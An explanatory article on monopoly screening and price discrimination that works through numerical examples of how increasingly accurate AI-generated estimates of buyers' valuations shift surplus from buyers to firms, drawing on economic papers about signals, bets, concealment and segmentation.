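# Monopoly screening with accurate machine-generated signals: who gets the surplus, and whether to regulate it

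## What is monopoly screening, and why does private information protect buyers?

In monopoly screening, a firm without close competitors offers several versions of a product at different prices because it does not know how much each customer would pay. Customers reveal something about how much they would pay by the version they pick. Car makers do this with trim levels and software companies with basic and premium editions. Economists worked out the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, as part of a wider study of dealings in which one side knows more than the other. Its central result is that some customers pay less than they would have been willing to, because the firm cannot tell them apart from people who would refuse a higher price.

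Firms now collect a lot of personal data and use algorithms to estimate what each customer would pay. Economists and lawmakers disagree about how much protection buyers still get from their private information when those estimates are accurate, and about whether governments should intervene if that protection disappears.

### The seller's problem

In the standard model, a single seller faces many buyers, each of whom wants at most one unit. A buyer's *type* is what the seller would like to know about the buyer, which here is how much the buyer values quality. A buyer of type θ who gets a product of quality q at price p gains θq − p. The seller knows how common each type is, but not the type of any particular buyer.

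The seller can write any menu of qualities and prices, but buyers are free to choose from it, and that freedom puts two conditions on the menu. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2022), in *Screening with Persuasion*, write them as inequalities. In slightly simpler notation they are:

- θq(θ) − p(θ) ≥ 0, the *participation constraint*: each type does at least as well by buying as by walking away.
- θq(θ) − p(θ) ≥ θq(θ′) − p(θ′), the *incentive constraint*: no type prefers the option meant for another type θ′.

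*Consumer surplus* is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay. *Total surplus* is consumer surplus plus the firm's profit. Prices cancel out of total surplus because a higher price only moves money from buyer to seller, so the total depends on who gets which quality and what it costs to make. The *first-best* is the allocation with the highest total surplus, which a planner would choose if types were known. An *information rent* is the gain that a buyer keeps because the seller cannot tell the buyer's type.

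### Where menus fit among the kinds of price discrimination

The usual classification of price discrimination comes from Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which distinguished three degrees. Under first-degree discrimination, the seller charges the most that the buyer would pay for each unit, which leaves no consumer surplus. Under third-degree discrimination, the seller groups customers by an observable characteristic and charges each group its own price, as with student discounts.

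The term "second-degree" has changed meaning. Pigou meant a seller with a limited number of prices, who sells at price x to all demand above x, at a lower price y to the demand between y and x, and so on down. With enough prices, this approaches first-degree discrimination. In the modern sense, which Varian (1987) gives in the survey *Price Discrimination*, everyone faces the same price list, but the list charges differently for different quantities. Menus of qualities work the same way, so screening is a form of second-degree discrimination. Stole (2007) draws the practical dividing line by whether the firm can observe differences between customers directly or has to use a menu to reveal them.

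Pigou thought the first degree was only of academic interest. To practise it, a firm would have to bargain separately with every customer, at "enormous cost and trouble" and with many opportunities for mistakes and for bribing its agents. He wrote that only the third degree is found in real life.

### Two kinds of buyer, worked through

Suppose a product of quality q costs q²/2 to make, so each extra unit of quality costs more than the one before. Half the buyers ("low buyers") value each unit of quality at 2, and the other half ("high buyers") value it at 3.

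A seller who can see each buyer's type maximizes profit by raising quality until the next small improvement costs as much as the buyer values it. That means quality 2 for low buyers and quality 3 for high buyers. The low buyer's product is worth 4 and costs 2, for a surplus of 2, while the high buyer's is worth 9 and costs 4.5, for a surplus of 4.5. The average surplus is 3.25 per buyer. By charging 4 and 9, the seller keeps all of it as profit and leaves buyers only just willing to buy.

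This is first-degree price discrimination, and the outcome is first-best. Mussa and Rosen (1978) point out in *Monopoly and Product Quality* that such a seller supplies the same qualities as a competitive market would. Competing firms would set prices equal to cost, at 2 and 4.5, and the same surplus of 3.25 would go to the buyers instead of the seller.

Now suppose the seller cannot see types and offers both versions to everyone, at prices of 4 and 9. High buyers gain nothing from the expensive version. The cheap one is worth 3 × 2 = 6 to them, so they buy it at 4 and gain 2. Everyone then buys the cheap version, and profit falls to 2 per buyer.

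One way to fix this is to cut the price of the better version. High buyers will choose it if they gain at least the 2 they could get from the cheap version, so the price can be at most 7. At that price, the seller earns 2 from each low buyer and 2.5 from each high buyer, or 2.25 on average. Both qualities are still efficient, because the seller has changed only the price.

But the seller can earn more by making the cheap version worse. If that version has quality q, low buyers will pay at most 2q for it. At that price, a high buyer, who values it at 3q, would gain q by choosing it. The incentive constraint therefore caps the price of the better version at 9 − q, so each unit of quality removed from the cheap version raises the cap by 1.

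If the seller lowers the quality of the cheap version from 2 to 1.9, its price falls to 3.8 and its cost to 1.805, so profit on a low buyer falls from 2 to 1.995, a loss of 0.005. The price to a high buyer rises from 7 to 7.1, a gain of 0.1. The gain is first-order, since the high buyer's rent falls one for one with quality, while the loss is only second-order, since at the efficient quality the last bit of quality is worth almost exactly what it costs to produce. Mussa and Rosen make this argument for quality, and *Monopoly with Incomplete Information* (Maskin and Riley, 1984) makes it for quantity.

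The loss grows as the cuts go deeper. Profit per buyer is

½(2q − q²/2) + ½(9 − q − 4.5) = ½(4.5 + q − q²/2),

which is highest at q = 1. The best menu is quality 1 at a price of 2 and quality 3 at a price of 8. The seller makes 1.5 on each low buyer and 3.5 on each high buyer. High buyers keep a rent of 9 − 8 = 1, and low buyers keep nothing.

| Per buyer, on average | Cheap version | Better version | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
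|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, types known | quality 2 at 4 | quality 3 at 9 | 3.25 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Monopoly, types unknown, efficient qualities | quality 2 at 4 | quality 3 at 7 | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Monopoly, types unknown, best menu | quality 1 at 2 | quality 3 at 8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Competition | quality 2 at 2 | quality 3 at 4.5 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

Nobody receives the 0.25 that is lost under the best menu. Low buyers would have paid the cost of a better product, but the seller withholds it only because high buyers would want it too. The menu still earns the seller more than a single product would. With one product, the firm could sell quality 2 to everyone for a profit of 2 per buyer, or quality 3 to high buyers alone for 2.25.

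### Who the protection covers

The rent goes to high buyers, who already get the most out of the product, because only they can gain by posing as the other type. A low buyer who posed as a high one would pay 8 for something worth 6 to them. Low buyers can only threaten to walk away, so the seller can charge them the full amount the product is worth to them.

So private information protects only buyers who value the product highly, and only when enough other buyers value it less. Under the condition that Mussa and Rosen derive for two types, the cheap version in this example has quality 2 − h/(1 − h), where h is the share of high buyers. That quality is about 1.67 when a quarter of buyers are high and 1 when half are. At two thirds it reaches zero, so the seller drops the cheap version and charges high buyers the full 9, which leaves them no rent. Low buyers then get no product.

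With many types instead of two, the logic carries over. Let F(θ) be the share of buyers below type θ and f(θ) the density of buyers at θ. Where the seller can treat each type separately, Mussa and Rosen show that it raises quality for type θ until marginal cost equals

θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

The subtracted term measures what the seller loses on higher types. Giving type θ slightly more quality makes that version more tempting to them, so the seller has to cut the prices they pay. A buyer's rent is the sum, over all lower types, of the qualities those types receive; in the two-type case that sum is 1 × (3 − 2). The seller can exclude many low types. In one of Mussa and Rosen's examples, with tastes spread evenly from zero upwards, the monopolist serves only half of the customers whom a competitive market would serve. For some distributions, the seller also gives neighbouring types the same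 version.

Maskin and Riley generalize these results. Their key assumption is that a buyer with higher demand also values each additional unit more, whatever the quantity. Without some assumption of this kind, sorting buyers is much more complicated. Under this assumption, each type of buyer is tempted only by the option meant for the type just below, the lowest type gets no surplus, and only the highest type gets the efficient amount. In a broad class of cases, the seller's most profitable price list offers quantity discounts, as shops and utilities do. The same mathematics applies to an employer with power over wages who does not know how burdensome each worker finds effort, and to a regulator who does not know a producer's costs.

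One of these results depends on an assumption about costs. In the older models, each unit has its own production cost, which depends on its quality. A software developer instead pays once to develop the best version and can then remove features at almost no cost. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026) study this case in *Screening in digital monopolies*. Since withholding features saves no money, efficiency would require giving every buyer the full product. Their monopolist may still sell reduced versions to low types, and it also invests too little in the best version, so even the highest types get less than the efficient quality. They note that a seller who could observe types would supply the efficient version to everyone and take all the surplus.

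### Market power and resale

Varian says a firm can price discriminate only if it has some market power, a way to sort customers, and a way to prevent resale.

Market power enters through the participation constraint. In the example, a buyer who walks away gets zero because there is no other seller. Competition would improve that alternative. If a rival offered quality 3 at a price of 6, high buyers could gain 3 by switching, and the seller could no longer charge them 8 for a product that costs 4.5 to make.

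Resale matters most when prices depend on who the buyers are rather than what they choose. The seller who sees types, for example, offers quality 2 to low buyers only, for 4. A low buyer could resell it to a high buyer for 5. The high buyer values it at 6 and gains nothing from the official offer, so both would be better off by 1. With enough such resale, the seller could not keep charging high buyers 9. Pigou collected cases in which such trade is hard. Nobody can resell a doctor's treatment, and a copper merchant cannot turn copper into coal during a railway journey to get the coal rate. Sellers sometimes used contracts to discourage resale where it was possible. Before the First World War, the Ruhr coal syndicate added 3 marks per ton to the price when industrial customers resold to certain users.

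He also saw that customers can switch to the lower-priced group even when they cannot resell the good. If a railway charged one fare to passengers carrying pencils and another to those without, everyone would switch to the cheaper fare, and the railway would gain nothing. But charging the poor less for medical care does not lead the rich to become poor. A seller therefore needs to base its prices on a mark that people cannot easily change or fake.

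Menus need less protection from resale than personal prices do, and Mussa and Rosen assume that the seller *cannot* prevent resale. Every customer can buy every version at the posted price, so a middleman cannot profit from reselling it. Quantity discounts are a partial exception because, as Maskin and Riley observe, customers can band together and buy in bulk. Bergemann and colleagues go further and assume that personalised prices are unavailable in digital markets, because search engines and comparison sites let buyers see what is on offer and at what price. This assumption fails when a firm shows each customer a private price.

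That leaves the ability to sort. Varian gives two reasons why sellers rarely make each customer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at the highest price that customer would accept. They cannot credibly promise to stop bargaining after a refusal, and they do not know the customer's preferences well enough to name the price. Without these obstacles, he would expect sellers to make such offers. Data about individuals can reduce the second obstacle. A *signal* is an estimate of a person's type that the firm obtains from data. It moves the seller away from the third row of the table and towards the first. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (2025) describes a monopolist who nears the first-best as its signals become precise, but the gains are divided very unevenly. Real estimates contain errors, though, and a seller who trusts a wrong one can lose a sale. What happens to the high buyer's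 rent of 1, and to the missing 0.25, when the seller knows the buyer's type almost exactly?

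## How does an accurate signal let the firm take the surplus?

With an exact estimate of every buyer's type, the seller takes the high buyers' rent. It also gains the 0.25 of surplus previously lost, because it no longer has a reason to make the cheap version worse. Profit rises from 2.5 to 3.25 per buyer, and consumer surplus falls to zero.

Real estimates are not exact, so it matters how quickly the buyers' share of the surplus shrinks as estimates improve. That depends greatly on what the firm can do with an estimate. If the firm can only set prices, buyers keep a surplus roughly as large as the firm's errors. In theory, though, a firm that can get buyers to bet on what its estimate will be could take the whole surplus even with a very poor estimate.

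### A signal with noise in it

The claim that a monopolist nears the first-best comes from a model by Zhang and Zhang, in *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry*. A firm deals with a person whose type θ it cannot see, and a generative AI system supplies a signal

s = θ + ε,

where ε is a random error that averages zero and has variance σθ². The smaller this variance, the more accurate the signal. The model is about an employer and a worker, and it has a second signal for the worker's effort, but the reasoning about types carries over to buyers.

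The firm also knows something about the population. Say that types follow a bell curve with average μ0 and variance σ0². Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, combines this knowledge with the signal. The firm's new estimate is a weighted average of s and μ0, with weight σ0²/(σ0² + σθ²) on the signal. The variance that remains is

σ0²σθ² / (σ0² + σθ²).

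Suppose that customers would pay 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and that the signal's error has a standard deviation of 10. The firm then puts a weight of 400/500 = 0.8 on the signal. If a customer's signal is 130, the firm's estimate is 124, and the standard deviation around it is about 9 instead of 20. When the signal is much more accurate than the firm's general knowledge, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the signal's own error. For example, if that error has a standard deviation of only 2, the standard deviation around the firm's estimate is also about 2.

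Zhang and Zhang prove this formula, which is textbook statistics. It shows that the firm knows more, but not what the firm does with the knowledge, and they mostly assert the rest of the argument without proof. To show that the firm can separate people by type, they divide the range of types into intervals, write one contract for each, and state that everyone will choose the right contract. They also make the width of the intervals proportional to σθ², which cannot be right because the typical error is σθ. With a typical error of 0.1, the intervals would be on the order of 0.01 wide, and the signal would usually point to the wrong one. Intervals several times as wide as σθ would avoid the problem.

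The argument about welfare has a similar gap. The paper correctly notes that welfare is highest when the firm knows everything. It then states, without deriving it, that welfare falls whenever the error variance rises, so it doesn't establish how welfare changes between ignorance and full knowledge. A formula in the appendix also has the information rent falling as the signal gets noisier, which contradicts the text and is presumably a sign error.

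Proposition 4.1 states the monopoly result without a proof. According to the accompanying text, agents end up with their reservation utility, which is what they would have if they walked away. The result hardly needs a proof at the limit, because there it is first-degree price discrimination.

The paper is wrong about who loses from accurate signals. According to Proposition 2.1, they minimize the information rents of "low-quality agents", but in the standard model these agents have no rent to lose. Laffont and Martimort (2001) show in *The Theory of Incentives I* that the rent goes to what they call the efficient type. Among suppliers or workers, this is the one with low costs, and among a monopolist's customers, the one who values the product most. In the running example, an accurate signal makes each high buyer lose 1, while low buyers lose nothing and their product improves from quality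 1 to quality 2.

### What buyers keep when the firm only sets a price

A simpler product makes it easier to see how rents shrink as the firm's error shrinks. Suppose the firm sells one item, which costs nothing to make, at a take-it-or-leave-it price. Its data give a group of buyers an estimated value of 100, and their true values are equally likely to lie anywhere within d of that estimate, where d is the size of the firm's error.

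At d = 50, values run from 50 to 150. The share of buyers who accept a price p is (150 − p)/100, so profit per buyer is p(150 − p)/100. This is highest at p = 75, where three quarters of the group buy. The firm earns 56.25 per buyer, and buyers gain 28.1. The remaining 15.6 is lost because the quarter of buyers with values between 50 and 75 don't get the item, even though it costs nothing to make.

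| Error d | Best price | Share who buy | Profit | Consumer surplus | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 75 | 3/4 | 56.25 | 28.1 | 15.6 |
| 33.3 | 66.7 | all | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 25 | 75 | all | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | all | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 99 | all | 99 | 1 | 0 |

As the firm's error d shrinks, lost trades disappear well before buyers' surplus does. At d = 33.3 everybody already buys, yet buyers still get a third of the surplus. Once the error is this small, the firm no longer gains by risking sales for a higher price. At d = 25, for example, it can sell to everyone at 75. Charging 76 would gain 1 on almost every buyer but lose one buyer in fifty, each worth 75, for an average loss of 1.5 per buyer. The firm therefore charges the lowest value in the range, and the average buyer keeps exactly d. As d falls from 100 to 33.3, better data also benefit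 buyers, whose surplus rises from 25 to 33.3. Below 33.3, better data only move money from buyers to the firm.

The signal also changes which buyers keep a rent. In the screening model without data, buyers kept a rent because they valued the product highly, whereas here they keep one because the firm has underestimated them. At d = 10, a buyer with a value of 110 pays 90 and keeps 20, while a buyer with a value of 90 keeps nothing. Buyers in another group, with an estimate of 200 and the same error, pay 190 and keep 10 on average. This is the same average as in the first group, though they value the product twice as much.

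Real errors rarely stay within a fixed band. If they follow a bell curve, as in Zhang and Zhang's model, every price carries some risk of being too high. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki, 2025) studies a seller with a machine-learned prediction of each buyer's value and finds that revenue collapses if the seller charges that prediction. Half of such errors are upward, and a price one cent too high loses the sale just as a price 20 too high does. So making the errors smaller does not help a seller who charges the prediction.

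Charging somewhat less than the estimate does help. Lobel and colleagues show that a discount of σ√(2 log(b/σ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the error and b the highest possible value, brings revenue close to the best achievable, and the shortfall vanishes as σ shrinks. With b = 200 and σ = 10, the discount is about 24.5, and fewer than one buyer in a hundred faces a price above their value. With σ = 1, the discount is about 3.3, so a tenfold gain in accuracy cuts it by a factor of 7.5. Most buyers keep a surplus near the discount, so rents still shrink towards zero, only a little more slowly than the error.

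Lobel and colleagues separately consider predictions that fail completely. They call a prediction a hallucination when it looks plausible for the population but has no connection with the buyer in question. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 200, and the signal is exact for one buyer in five and a hallucination for the other four. The seller cannot tell which signals are exact. Without any signal, it would charge 100 and earn 50 per buyer. If it always set its price equal to the signal, it would earn about 47 per buyer, less than with no signal at all.

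Under the best pricing rule in this example, the seller ignores signals below 50 and charges 100, because a low price would earn little even if the signal were true. Between 50 and 125, it charges a price equal to the signal. Above 125, it charges 125, because a higher price would lose too many of the buyers for whom the signal is false. This rule earns about 54 per buyer, so a signal that is wrong four times out of five is worth about 4 per buyer to a seller that only sets prices. Lobel and colleagues find that the same pattern of ignoring, following and capping holds in general, though for some distributions the seller follows the signal again at the very top.

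### Is accuracy needed at all?

So far, the firm has seen its signal before making an offer. Riordan and Sappington (1988), in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information*, reverse the order. In their model, a buyer orders goods from a supplier who privately knows the costs. After the supplier has chosen a contract, a public signal related to those costs appears, and the payment can depend on it. Under fairly broad conditions, the supplier gains nothing from its private information, even if the signal is weak, as long as the supplier is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome.

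Suppose the seller offers the two kinds of buyer both versions at their efficient qualities, priced at 4 and 9. High buyers could again gain 2 by choosing the cheap version, so the seller attaches a bet to it. After the purchase, a signal comes out as "low" or "high", and it matches the buyer's true type 60% of the time. The buyer gets 4 back if the signal is low and pays another 6 if it is high.

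For a real low buyer, this bet is fair, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, so low buyers still break even on average. For a high buyer posing as a low one, the odds are reversed, and the bet costs 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2 on average, which cancels the gain from posing. High buyers are therefore no worse off buying the better version at 9, and the seller earns the full 3.25 even though the signal is right only 60% of the time.

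With accuracy a, the stakes that just deter high buyers are

- win 2(1 − a)/(2a − 1) if the signal comes out low,
- pay 2a/(2a − 1) if it comes out high.

At 90% accuracy, the low buyer wins 0.25 or pays 2.25. At 51%, it would win 49 or pay 51, for a product that costs 4. In this model, the firm can take the full surplus at either accuracy, and higher accuracy just makes the bet smaller.

Laffont and Martimort explain why even a slightly informative signal lets the firm leave buyers no rent. With two types and two possible signals, the contract contains four payments, one for each combination of type and signal. These payments must satisfy a participation constraint and an incentive constraint for each type. Four payments are enough to make all four constraints hold with equality, so neither type gets a rent, whatever qualities the firm wants to supply. This fails only if the signal is equally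 likely to come out high for both types, because it then carries no information.

They also consider a firm that sees the same signal before making its offer but cannot write it into a contract. The firm then revises its beliefs and designs an ordinary menu for each signal. At 60% accuracy, 60% of the buyers who produce a high signal are high, so the formula from the two-type example, 2 − h/(1 − h), gives the cheap version a quality of 0.5. After a low signal, its quality is 1.33. High buyers keep a rent of 0.5 after a high signal and 1.33 after a low one, or 0.83 on average. The table compares these menus with the bets.

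| Accuracy | High buyer's average rent, menus | Profit, menus | Low buyer wins or pays, bet | Profit, bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 1 | 2.5 | no bet works | 2.5 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 2.54 | 4 or 6 | 3.25 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 2.77 | 1 or 3 | 3.25 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 3.05 | 0.25 or 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 3.23 | 0.02 or 2.02 | 3.25 |

A signal that is 60% accurate is worth 0.04 per buyer to a firm that uses it to write menus and 0.75 to a firm that uses it for bets. At 99% accuracy, it is worth almost the same in both uses. Errors protect buyers under menus in the same way as under posted prices. At 90% accuracy, nine in ten high buyers get no rent, while the tenth, misclassified as a low buyer, keeps 1.89.

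In *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry*, agents are risk-neutral, payments depend on the signals, and the participation constraint only has to hold on average over the signal's errors. Bets work under these conditions, so with a finite list of types, the firm could take the whole surplus using a noisy signal, and σθ² would not need to approach zero. The effort signal does not need to be accurate either, because in the paper's appendix the wage that induces a given effort does not depend on how noisy that signal is. Noise only makes pay more volatile, which risk-neutral people do not mind.

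### More types, and harder bets

With more than two types, the firm has to deter more lies at once. *On the Optimal Use of Correlated Information in Contractual Design* (Danau and Vinella, 2018) explains why this is difficult. Suppose suppliers can have low, middling or high costs. Low-cost suppliers are tempted to claim middling costs to get a higher payment. The firm can deter them with a bet that goes badly for low-cost suppliers, but the same bet goes well for high-cost suppliers, who may start to claim middling costs too. The firm has to find stakes that deter both.

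According to the abstract of *Optimal contracts with public ex post information*, either of two conditions is sufficient. The first is that the signal has at least as many dimensions as the type. The second is that some value of the signal becomes steadily more likely as costs rise, and its probability is more concave in the type than the supplier's cost is. Roughly, the odds of the bet then change faster among the low-cost types, who gain from overstating their costs, than among the high-cost types, who might be drawn in.

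Crémer and McLean found a more general condition in the same year, as Danau and Vinella recount. Each type has its own list of probabilities for the possible signals. If no type's list is a weighted combination of the others' lists, the firm can design a bet for each type that is fair for that type but loses money on average for every other type. It can then raise the stakes until no type profits from lying, however large the gain would be without the bet. Crémer and McLean had auctions in mind, where rivals' bids serve as the signal about each bidder. Their result needs no assumption about costs or tastes, and most signals satisfy the condition. Taken literally, it implies that people should almost never profit from private information.

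### Why firms do not sell this way

Nobody buys software under a contract that charges them 10 or nothing depending on how an algorithm later classifies them. One of several obstacles to such a contract is that, at 60% accuracy, four in ten honest low buyers would pay 10 for something worth 4 to them.

People dislike risk and want compensation for bearing it. For moderate risks, this compensation is roughly proportional to the variance of the outcome. The low buyer's outcome has a variance of 24 at 60% accuracy and 0.56 at 90%, so the weaker signal would require about 43 times as much compensation. With a weak signal, this could easily cost the firm more than the rent it saves.

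Laffont and Martimort point out that a buyer who ends up with a loss may also want to renege, and that this threat forces the firm to write a separate participation constraint for each outcome instead of one that holds on average. If the low buyer can return the product whenever the signal comes out high, the firm loses the part of the bet that deters high buyers.

Another obstacle arises when the firm makes the estimate itself. The signal in Riordan and Sappington's model is public, but a firm's own prediction is private, so the firm could always announce a high signal and collect the 6. Lobel and colleagues show that a seller with hallucination-prone predictions could also take the full surplus in principle, but only through "highly non-credible designs" that rely on private signals nobody can verify. They set these designs aside and assume that the seller discloses its signals. Nobody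 could sensibly bet on the estimate unless a court or an outside auditor could check it.

Finally, accuracy matters when law or poverty caps what a person can lose, which economists call *limited liability*. In the two-type example, the low buyer must be able to lose 2a/(2a − 1). To take the whole surplus, the firm needs 75% accuracy if the cap is 3 and 90% if it is 2.25. With a cap of 2 or less, no imperfect signal is enough, because the penalty must outweigh the gain of 2 from posing. In Danau and Vinella's more general model, the first-best likewise requires liability above a cut-off, which is lower when the signal is more informative.

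Below the cut-off, the firm cannot both trade efficiently and take the whole surplus. Danau and Vinella study a case with three types and three signals and conclude that the firm generally does best by leaving a rent to only one type. In the cases they consider, this is either the lowest-cost or the highest-cost type, depending on which rent costs the firm less given how common each type is.

A cap on buyers' losses has to be tight to protect them. Suppose that low buyers can lose at most 1, the signal is 90% accurate, and the seller can vary the quality of the cheap version after seeing the signal. The seller does best by delivering a quality of about 1.98 if the signal is low, which leaves the buyer a small gain, and 0.77 if it is high, which leaves the buyer a loss of 1. High buyers then gain nothing by posing as low buyers, so they get no rent. Profit is 3.21, compared with 3.05 if buyers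 can never lose and 3.25 in the first-best. Allowing a loss of 1, on a product that normally costs 4, lets the firm recover about four fifths of the profit it forgoes when buyers can never lose.

With the cap, an additional signal can also worsen the distortions caused by private information, and it can increase the person's rent. Kessler, Lülfesmann and Schmitz (2005) find this in *Endogenous Punishments in Agency with Verifiable Ex Post Information*, for a person with limited wealth whose largest possible penalty depends on the transaction itself. Their earlier working paper, *Optimal Contracting with Verifiable Ex Post Signals* (2000), distinguishes buyers from suppliers. When the person is a buyer, the firm may cut the quantity or quality even further below the efficient level than it would without the signal. When the person is a supplier, the firm may order too much, and in this case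 the rent may rise.

The difference makes sense given the worst outcome each party can face. A buyer who loses all their money still has the product, so a poorer product makes the penalty harsher. A supplier's worst outcome is to do the work and receive nothing, which hurts more when the order is large. In both cases, the firm distorts the trade so that it can impose a harsher penalty.

### Keeping the estimate secret

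A firm that cannot impose losses may still gain by not showing buyers what it knows. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (Tang, Tao and Wang, 2026) considers a signal that is either exact or a hallucination. The buyer knows which it is, for example because she remembers whether she accepted tracking cookies or shopped anonymously, but the seller does not. The paper examines how much the seller can earn in each case without knowing how often the signal fails.

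A seller that reveals the signal must trade off profit when the signal is exact against profit when it is a hallucination. For example, if it charges a price equal to the signal half of the time and the usual monopoly price the other half, it is guaranteed only half of the buyer's value in the first case and half of the ordinary monopoly profit in the second. Tang and colleagues show that a seller that keeps the signal secret can guarantee about 82% of both.

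Sometimes the seller can earn the buyer's full value when the signal is exact and the full monopoly profit when it is a hallucination. The paper proves this for any distribution in which the average value is no higher than the monopoly price. This includes the earlier example of values spread evenly between 0 and 200, where both are 100. In that example, the seller only has to offer the item at a price equal to its estimate, which the buyer doesn't see until she has accepted. A buyer who knows that the estimate is exact expects to pay her full value. A buyer who knows that it is a hallucination expects to pay 100 on average, and accepts if her value is higher. With one exact signal in five, the seller earns 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60, compared with 54 from the best open pricing rule. But the buyer is again taking a gamble, since one with a value of 110 may find that she has agreed to pay 180.

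Tang and colleagues also describe a scheme in which the buyer can still say no. The seller sets a default price and invites the buyer to guess the secret signal. If she guesses right, she can buy at a discount. Otherwise, she can pay the default price or leave. If the signal is exact, she knows what it is because it equals her own value, and the seller gets all of that value through the discounted price. If the signal is hallucinated, she has no idea what to guess and faces the default price, and the seller is sure of at least half of the ordinary monopoly profit. Tang and colleagues regard the guessing step as mainly a theoretical device, but buyers often do know better than the firm how much it has learned about them.

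In general, how much more a firm can earn by keeping its signal secret depends on whether it may pay its customers. *The Value of Information Concealment* (Fu, Liaw and colleagues, 2017) requires that a buyer never loses, whatever the signal turns out to be. If the firm can pay buyers, a secret signal can earn arbitrarily more than a disclosed one. In the paper's example, the signal is nearly always blank and very occasionally exact. The firm asks buyers to state their value and charges them all of it when the signal is blank. Exact signals earn nothing directly, but the firm pays a prize when one confirms what a buyer said, which makes it worthwhile to tell the truth.

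The example is extreme, though. The bound in their proof guarantees that the secret scheme beats an openly posted price only when the highest possible value is more than 500 million times the lowest. Fu and colleagues prove that, without payments to buyers, the firm earns at most three times as much from secrecy as from posting the best price for each signal, provided the values behind each signal have a *regular* distribution. A distribution is regular if θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ), the expression from the screening model, rises with θ, as it does for many common distributions.

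With accurate signals, the limit is much lower than that. In the posted-price example with an error of 10, a firm that openly charges 90 already takes 90 of the 100 available. If buyers can always walk away, no scheme, secret or open, can add more than the remaining 10.

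## Does society gain when the signal gets more accurate?

A perfect signal maximizes total surplus, raising it from 3.0 to 3.25 per buyer in the running example. But a moderately accurate signal can reduce total surplus below its level with no signal. Better signals never lower the firm's profit, because the firm can ignore them. Buyers may gain or lose from a moderately accurate signal, depending on how many of them value the product highly.

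### Why total surplus can fall first

The market again has equal numbers of low buyers, who value each unit of quality at 2, and high buyers, who value it at 3. A signal matches the buyer's type with probability a, and the seller offers the most profitable menu for each signal. The figures are per buyer and rounded.

| Accuracy a | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
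| 0.6 | 2.54 | 0.42 | 2.96 |
| 2/3 | 2.63 | 0.25 | 2.88 |
| 0.8 | 2.86 | 0.18 | 3.04 |
| 0.9 | 3.05 | 0.09 | 3.15 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 0 | 3.25 |

Total surplus is lowest when the signal is right two thirds of the time, and it returns to 3.0 only when accuracy reaches about 77%.

The fall comes entirely from the low buyers' product, since high buyers get quality 3 with or without the signal. Without a signal, every low buyer gets quality 1. At 60% accuracy, as before, the cheap version has quality 1.33 for people with a low signal and 0.5 for people with a high one, so six in ten low buyers get a better product and four in ten get a worse one. Their average quality is still exactly 1. A low buyer's product creates a surplus of 2q − q²/2, where q is its quality, so going from 1 to 1.33 adds 0.28, but going from 1 to 0.5 removes 0.63. Averaged over all low buyers, the gain is 0.17 and the loss is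 0.25.

At an accuracy of two thirds, the seller stops offering the cheap version to buyers with a high signal. It cannot treat the low buyers in that group any worse, so society only gains from further accuracy. Fewer low buyers get a high signal, and the cheap version offered to buyers with a low signal keeps improving.

The seller would want the signal even when it makes society worse off. A signal that is right two thirds of the time raises profit by about 0.13 per buyer but lowers buyer surplus by 0.25.

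### When most buyers value the product highly

Now suppose that three quarters of the buyers are high. Without a signal, the seller drops the cheap version and charges high buyers the full 9, so consumer surplus is zero.

| Accuracy a | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 3.38 | 0 | 3.38 |
| 0.7 | 3.42 | 0.16 | 3.58 |
| 0.8 | 3.53 | 0.19 | 3.72 |
| 0.95 | 3.78 | 0.07 | 3.85 |
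| 1 | 3.88 | 0 | 3.88 |

Buyers gain only when the signal is more than 60% accurate but not perfect. Up to 60%, nothing changes, because even the people with a low signal include at least two high buyers for every low one. Above that, the seller brings back the cheap version for people with a low signal, so the high buyers among them get a rent. At 80% accuracy, one high buyer in five has a low signal and keeps a rent of 1.25. With a perfect signal, no high buyer has a low signal, so consumer surplus is zero again.

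Bergemann, Heumann and Wang (2024), in *Screening and Segmenting*, explain why the two markets differ. Let r be the number of high buyers for each low buyer in a group. In this example, the cheap version has quality 2 − r, which is also the rent of each high buyer, so the group's rents come to r(2 − r) per low buyer. Buyers do best at r = 1, because a smaller r means fewer high buyers to collect a rent, while a larger r leads the seller to lower the quality of the cheap version, which reduces each high buyer's rent.

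The market with equal numbers already has that ratio, so dividing it into groups cannot raise consumer surplus. With three high buyers for every low one, the best division for buyers puts all the low buyers in a group with an equal number of high buyers and leaves the remaining high buyers by themselves. Consumer surplus is then 0.25, a little more than any noisy signal of the kind in the table can achieve. High buyers get quality 3 in both groups but pay 8 in the mixed group and 9 by themselves. Bergemann, Heumann and Wang show that the best division for buyers always gives buyers of the same type the same quality at different prices. They also show that, under mild conditions, every division harms buyers if and only if demand is more elastic than a threshold that depends on the firm's costs.

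In both markets, buyers get no surplus when the outcome is fully efficient. The cheap version reaches its efficient quality of 2 only when r is zero, and nobody earns a rent in a group without high buyers. This conflict arises because the firm sells a menu of versions. When a firm sells a single product, the outcome can be efficient and still leave buyers with a large surplus.

### The surplus triangle

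*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) studies a seller with one product and buyers who each want one unit. Any signal produces a *segmentation*, a division of buyers into groups that the seller can charge different prices. The paper works out every combination of profit and consumer surplus that segmentation can produce.

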